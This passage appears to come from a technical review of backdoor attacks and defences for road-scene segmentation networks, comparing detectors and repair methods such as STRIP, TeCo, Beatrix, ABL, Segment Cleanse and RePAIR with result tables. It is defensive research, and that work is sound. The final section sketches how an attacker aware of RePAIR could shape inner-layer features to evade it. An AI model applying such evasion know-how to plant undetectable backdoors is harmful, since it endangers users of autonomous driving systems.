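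STRIP may face another obstacle besides averaging. The backdoor acts on cars, and blending a street scene with another picture obscures the cars as well as the patch, so the output at the cars' pixels can vary even when the trigger survives. STRIP would suit the 2021 road-scene attack better, because that attack's output does not depend on what the image shows.

TeCo applies 15 image corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, and measures how severe each must be to change a classifier's prediction. The required severity is usually similar across corruptions for a clean image, but it may differ for a triggered one, for instance because blur destroys the patch while a change of brightness does not. TeCo therefore flags images for which the required severity varies widely.

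This requires a clear point at which the prediction changes. A classifier's label either changes or stays the same, but almost any corruption changes some pixels in a label map. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the maps before and after corruption and counted the prediction as changed when their mIoU fell below a threshold. If blur disables the trigger and a car reappears, this mainly affects the IoU of the car and road classes. The same blur can also degrade the predictions for poles, fences and distant people, so a drop below the threshold mostly reflects general damage to the map.

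Beatrix looks at the features inside the network. It records which channels tend to be active together, using a Gram matrix:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p} F_{i,p}\,F_{j,p}$$

Here $F_{i,p}$ is the value of channel $i$ at position $p$. From clean images, the defender learns the normal range of these sums for each class and then flags any input outside the range for its class. An image with a label map has no single class, so Zhang and colleagues first used the class that covers the largest area, typically road, and then tried car for every image. Summing over positions also dilutes the effect of a small patch, much as averaging the entropy does.

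They report AUC values close to 0.5 for nearly all combinations of detector and attack, and conclude that the detectors do no better than guessing. AUC normally measures how well a score ranks triggered images against clean ones across all thresholds. But the values reported for TeCo change with the threshold, which a true AUC cannot do, and those for Beatrix always equal its accuracy. The reported values appear to be the average of two rates at one threshold, the share of triggered images flagged and the share of clean images passed. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of triggered images flagged, followed by the percentage of clean images flagged, which can be calculated from the first percentage and the reported average.

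| Attack | STRIP | TeCo, most sensitive setting | Beatrix, using car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black line of 2021 | 3 / 13 | 25 / 16 | 1 / 1 |
| Checkerboard (OFBA) | 2 / 5 | 24 / 12 | 1 / 0 |
| Hello Kitty | 4 / 12 | 31 / 16 | 20 / 14 |
| Car to person | 11 / 25 | 17 / 17 | 0 / 0 |
| Car to road | 9 / 8 | 38 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
| Road to car | 10 / 6 | 12 / 15 | 11 / 8 |
| Pavement to road | 4 / 6 | 14 / 17 | 55 / 24 |
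| Single car to road | 9 / 14 | 21 / 15 | 6 / 4 |
| Red car to road | 8 / 9 | 27 / 16 | 12 / 8 |

STRIP flagged clean images more often than triggered ones in seven of the nine attacks. Dilution alone would leave a weak signal in the right direction, so the attacked pixels probably did not have low entropy to begin with. TeCo picks up some signal when the attack hides cars, but it misses 62 per cent of the attacks and falsely flags one in six clean images. At its strictest setting it flagged nothing, so it is of little practical use.

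The three detectors found the Hello Kitty trigger in at most 31 per cent of images, although a person would notice it. This bears on *ConSeg*, which describes conspicuous triggers as easy for existing defences to detect and uses a natural trigger meant to be harder to find.

Beatrix's one partial success, against the attack that turns pavement into road, is puzzling. Zhang and colleagues explain that this attack affects a large part of the image and so shifts the overall statistics. But Beatrix worked only with car as the reference class, although the attack does not relabel cars. With the largest class as the reference, it flagged only 6 per cent of the attack's images.

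The benchmark is less conclusive than it looks because it uses single thresholds, and a badly chosen threshold can hide useful information in a score. However, Zhang and colleagues also plotted the scores for clean and triggered images, and the distributions overlap heavily. None of these studies tried scoring small regions separately and taking the most suspicious one. That would avoid the dilution but give every image many chances to produce a false alarm.

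Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) is for people who must train on untrusted data. Classifiers often learn triggered examples faster than clean ones, so the loss on triggered examples drops early. ABL sets aside the examples with the lowest loss, then trains the model to do worse on them, which should break the link between trigger and target.

The loss of a segmented image is an average over its pixels, so a small group of victim pixels again has little effect on it. If ordinary pixels have a loss of 0.30 and the trigger has already brought the loss on a car down to 0.02, a car covering 6 per cent of the image lowers the average only to 0.283. A clean image of an easy scene could easily have a lower loss. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the losses of clean and poisoned images overlapped widely, and ABL left most of the backdoor in place. The Hello Kitty attack still succeeded on 71.8 per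 cent of car pixels and BADSEG's attacks on 77.5 to 90.9 per cent of their victim pixels. After the defence, clean mIoU was between 52 and 59 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a model without a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues credit ABL with mitigating the 2021 attack, but that attack's success rate fell only from 18.2 to 15.9 per cent.

### Reconstructing the trigger

*Neural Cleanse*, applied unchanged to a segmentation model, would search for a patch that makes the model label the whole image as road. A car-to-road backdoor has no such patch, because it leaves the labels of buildings and sky unchanged. The defender has to search instead for a patch that changes the labels in part of the image, without knowing which part the attacker chose. Li and colleagues expected this search to take too long.

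Segment Cleanse, which Mao and colleagues published with their checkerboard attack in 2023, searches for backdoors by reconstructing candidate triggers that change an object's label. If it finds one, it retrains the model to remove the backdoor. Brosch and Maag tested it on Cityscapes with 1,000 clean images, a third the size of the training set. They scanned all possible targets, with up to 100 rounds of optimisation, and then retrained only the decoder, the part of the network that turns features into a label map.

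| Attack | DeepLabV3+ before | DeepLabV3+ after | SegFormer before | SegFormer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty, nearest neighbour | 88.6 | 0.4 | 26.4 | 21.1 |
| Hello Kitty, random labels | 97.4 | 0.9 | 28.7 | 22.7 |
| *ConSeg* | 86.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 | 75.5 |
| Checkerboard (OFBA) | 60.8 | 0.8 | 45.3 | 37.0 |
| BADSEG, car to road | 95.5 | 3.3 | 87.4 | 80.7 |
| BADSEG, car to person | 97.0 | 94.2 | 86.2 | 85.3 |
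| BADSEG, road to car | 96.9 | 96.9 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| BADSEG, pavement to road | 96.8 | 37.0 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

On DeepLabV3+, Segment Cleanse nearly eliminated four attacks without lowering clean mIoU. All four use an artificial patch to make the model label cars as road. Segment Cleanse did not change the success rate of *ConSeg*, which uses a natural trigger. The search probably found no suspicious pattern because the trigger is a whole motorcycle rather than a small patch. The method also failed when the target class was an object (person or car). The paper gives no detection results, so it is unclear whether the method missed these backdoors or found them and failed to remove them.

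The defence may have failed on SegFormer more because of the retraining than the search. In DeepLabV3+, the atrous filters that combine distant parts of the image come after the main feature extractor, so retraining the later layers can break the link between patch and car. SegFormer combines distant parts mostly through attention inside its encoder, which the defence did not change. Retraining the whole network after the search would test this explanation.

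### How RePAIR reverses the shift

Brosch and Maag designed RePAIR for a user who has a finished model and unlabelled images, some of which may carry the trigger. The user does not need to know the trigger, the victim class or the target class.

They describe a backdoor as a shift of probability from one class to another. Let $p$ be the list of class probabilities that the model would give at a pixel without the trigger, and $q$ the list that it gives with the trigger. If $e_k$ is a list with a 1 for class $k$ and 0 for all others, moving an amount $s$ from victim $v$ to target $t$ gives

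$$q = p + s\,(e_t - e_v), \qquad 0 \leq s \leq p_v$$

The victim's lead over the target shrinks by $2s$, because one loses what the other gains. The order of the two changes when

$$s > \frac{p_v - p_t}{2}$$

For a pixel on a car, this could look as follows:

| Amount moved | Car | Road | Building | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | car |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | car |
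| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | tie |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | road |

To become the pixel's label, the target class must also score higher than every other class. If a pixel starts with 0.45 for car, 0.05 for road, 0.40 for building and 0.10 for pavement, moving 0.25 from car to road puts road ahead of car, but the label becomes building. The attack must move more than 0.35 to change the label to road.

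Moving $s$ back from target to victim would undo the attack, but a defender sees only $q$. As Brosch and Maag acknowledge, the equation is a simplification, since a real backdoor can also change the other classes. RePAIR therefore needs independent evidence of what each pixel showed.

That evidence comes from inside the network. Brosch and Maag found that the inner layers often still represent an attacked car as a car, even when the final output is road. In DeepLabV3+, they take the features just before the atrous filters. They average the features of all pixels that the model itself labels as a given class, which gives a centre for each class, and assign every pixel to the centre with the highest cosine similarity. This produces a second label map without any human labels:

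```
final output    inner layers    flagged     repaired
B B B B         B B B B         . . . .     B B B B
B R R B         B C C B         . # # .     B C C B
R R R R         R R R R         . . . .     R R R R
```

In SegFormer, no single layer is enough, so RePAIR measures how similar a pixel's features are to the victim's and the target's centres in several layers. Logistic regression then weights these similarities and combines them into a probability. The labels used to train the regression again come from the model's own output.

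The first task is to find the attacked pair of classes. For each ordered pair $(a,b)$, the version for convolutional networks calculates the share of an image's pixels that the inner layers assign to $a$ and the final output assigns to $b$. In the example, the pair (car, road) scores 2/12, or 17 per cent, and every other pair scores zero. Real models also confuse similar classes without an attack, so the true pair must stand out from these ordinary errors. For transformers, RePAIR compares several kinds of evidence and then decides separately which of the two classes is the victim. If the evidence is too weak or contradictory, it makes no repairs.

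This step seems to require some triggered images in the user's collection, because without the trigger there is no unusual mismatch between the inner layers and the output. A user who has never recorded an attack might therefore have no protection against the first one. The paper does not report what share of the images carried the trigger.

Next, RePAIR needs examples of what the victim class normally looks like. It first discards images whose inner predictions are unstable. It then discards those in which evidence for the victim class has collapsed, or has weakened while the shift towards the target is unusually strong. It never readmits a discarded image to fill a quota. The defence stays inactive unless at least 24 images covering 75 per cent of the classes remain.

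When a new image arrives, RePAIR flags pixels that the inner layers assign to the victim class but the output assigns to the target class. To catch pixels with weaker evidence from the inner layers, a second test compares the target's lead over the victim, $q_t - q_v$, with the lead at similar pixels in the reference images. If similar pixels have a lead of about 0.1 and this one has 0.8, the excess of 0.7 is suspicious. Further tests compare the pixel's features with those of reference pixels from both classes.

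The correction starts with the features. For each flagged pixel, RePAIR finds similar victim pixels in the reference images, ignoring the direction that separates victim from target so that the attack's own shift does not distort the comparison. It moves the features towards those of the matches and runs the rest of the network again. If the output still favours the target, RePAIR can also adjust the raw scores $\ell$ from which the network computes its probabilities. To give the victim a lead of $m$, the smallest correction adds $d/2$ to the victim's score and subtracts $d/2$ from the target's, where

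$$d = \max\big(0,\; m - (\ell_v - \ell_t)\big)$$

If the scores are 1.0 for car and 4.0 for road, and the required lead is 0.5, then $d$ is 3.5 and the new scores are 2.75 for car and 2.25 for road. RePAIR may apply only part of this correction, depending on which test flagged the pixel. A final rule stops the altered features from creating new target pixels outside the flagged area.

Brosch and Maag also derive an upper limit on the success rate that remains:

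$$\text{ASR}_{\text{after}} \leq \text{ASR}_{\text{before}}\,\big[\eta + (1-\eta)\,\varepsilon\big] + \delta$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of successfully attacked pixels that RePAIR fails to flag, $\varepsilon$ the share of flagged ones that keep the target label, and $\delta$ the share of victim pixels that get the target label only after the repair. If the attack success rate is 95 per cent before repair, $\eta$ is 2 per cent, $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent and $\delta$ is zero, at most 2.8 per cent would remain. The formula adds up the possible failures but does not guarantee that any of them is rare. If the inner layers retain the true class, $\eta$ is small, but the paper does not report how often they do.

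### Results on Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC

The table compares RePAIR with the two defences that reduced clean accuracy the most in the same study. The first eight rows give the remaining attack success rate on Cityscapes, and the last gives average mIoU on clean images, all in per cent.

| Attack | DeepLabV3+, fine-tuning | DeepLabV3+, ABL | DeepLabV3+, RePAIR | SegFormer, fine-tuning | SegFormer, ABL | SegFormer, RePAIR |
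|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty, nearest neighbour | 56.4 | 83.9 | 1.2 | 26.6 | 10.9 | 0 |
| Hello Kitty, random labels | 12.4 | 94.6 | 1.0 | 35.4 | 15.1 | 0 |
| *ConSeg* | 84.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 93.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Checkerboard (OFBA) | 6.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 46.9 | 9.1 | 0 |
| BADSEG, car to road | 13.4 | 17.3 | 2.4 | 86.5 | 62.5 | 0 |
| BADSEG, car to person | 81.9 | 90.4 | 1.0 | 85.1 | 2.3 | 0 |
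| BADSEG, road to car | 86.4 | 86.2 | 0.5 | 89.7 | 73.4 | 0 |
| BADSEG, pavement to road | 97.7 | 92.2 | 7.9 | 95.1 | 17.6 | 0.3 |
| Clean mIoU | 37.7 | 41.0 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 22.5 | 72.3 |

RePAIR is the only defence in the study that worked against all eight attacks on both networks. The highest remaining attack success rate was 7.86 per cent on DeepLabV3+ and 0.54 per cent on SegFormer. The pavement-to-road attack was the hardest to repair on DeepLabV3+, perhaps because the two surfaces look so similar that the network's inner layers confuse them too.

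ABL leaves SegFormer with a clean mIoU of 22.5 per cent, which makes the model useless even though the defence otherwise seems to work well. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ABL, because Brosch and Maag did not train the models further to recover after the unlearning step.

RePAIR raised clean mIoU on DeepLabV3+ from 73.3 to 74.5 per cent, but lowered it on SegFormer from 75.8 to 72.3. The usual loss on SegFormer is probably larger, because one outlier may have improved. That model scored 48.3 without a defence, and the weakest model with RePAIR scored 53.1. If these are the same model, the other seven fell from an average of 79.7 to 75.0. On SegFormer, RePAIR flags only pixels that the model has assigned to the target class, so many of the new errors are probably real road that RePAIR relabels as cars. A vehicle might brake for these, as it would in BADSEG's road-to-car attack.

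None of the measures shows how many attacked pixels got their true class back. The success rate falls even if a hidden car is relabelled as a building, and the accuracy on triggered images leaves out the victim pixels. RePAIR pushes pixels towards the victim class, so most of them probably become cars again, as in Brosch and Maag's example image. The share of victim pixels with the correct label would be a better measure for a method meant to repair them.

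RePAIR was less effective on PASCAL VOC with DeepLabV3+. It lowered the success rate of the checkerboard attack from 99.7 to 8.5 per cent and that of BADSEG's person-to-background attack from 92.1 to 19.7 per cent. The other three attacks had barely worked before the repair, with success rates of 12 to 16 per cent, which fell to between 5 and 7 per cent. On SegFormer, all five attacks had success rates of 0.5 per cent or less after the repair. Brosch and Maag explain that the background class is too varied to have a typical appearance, and that ordinary confusion between people and background can mask the shift caused by the attack.

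With RePAIR, clean mIoU on PASCAL VOC was 58.2 per cent for DeepLabV3+ and 76.2 per cent for SegFormer. The paper does not give the scores without the defence, so its effect on clean mIoU is unknown. The backdoored DeepLabv3 models of Lan and colleagues scored about 74 per cent on this dataset, but they were trained on seven times as many images.

### Attackers who know the defence

Brosch and Maag did not test RePAIR against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker would try to change the inner layers as well as the output, so that a hidden car already has the features of road. RePAIR would then have no disagreement between the two to act on. An attacker who controls training could optimize for this directly, much as BadVSFM does in its encoder stage. An attacker who can only poison the data has less control over where in the network the backdoor forms. RePAIR's results suggest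 that, with the published attacks, much of the backdoor forms in the later layers.

The RePAIR experiments also left out BADSEG's instance-level and conditional attacks. An attack on one car among several should not hinder the step that locates pixels, since RePAIR examines each pixel separately. Finding the pair of classes could be harder, because the disagreement covers fewer pixels and may not stand out from ordinary errors.

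A backdoor with several victim classes is a more basic problem for RePAIR, which identifies only one victim class and one target class per model. The checkerboard attack plants such a backdoor, but the Cityscapes test measured only cars. Lan and colleagues' method can also turn cars, people and pavement into road at once, with a success rate of 86 per cent at a poisoning rate of 15 per cent. If RePAIR identified car and road as the attacked pair, it would have no reference for restoring the people and might turn some of them into cars.
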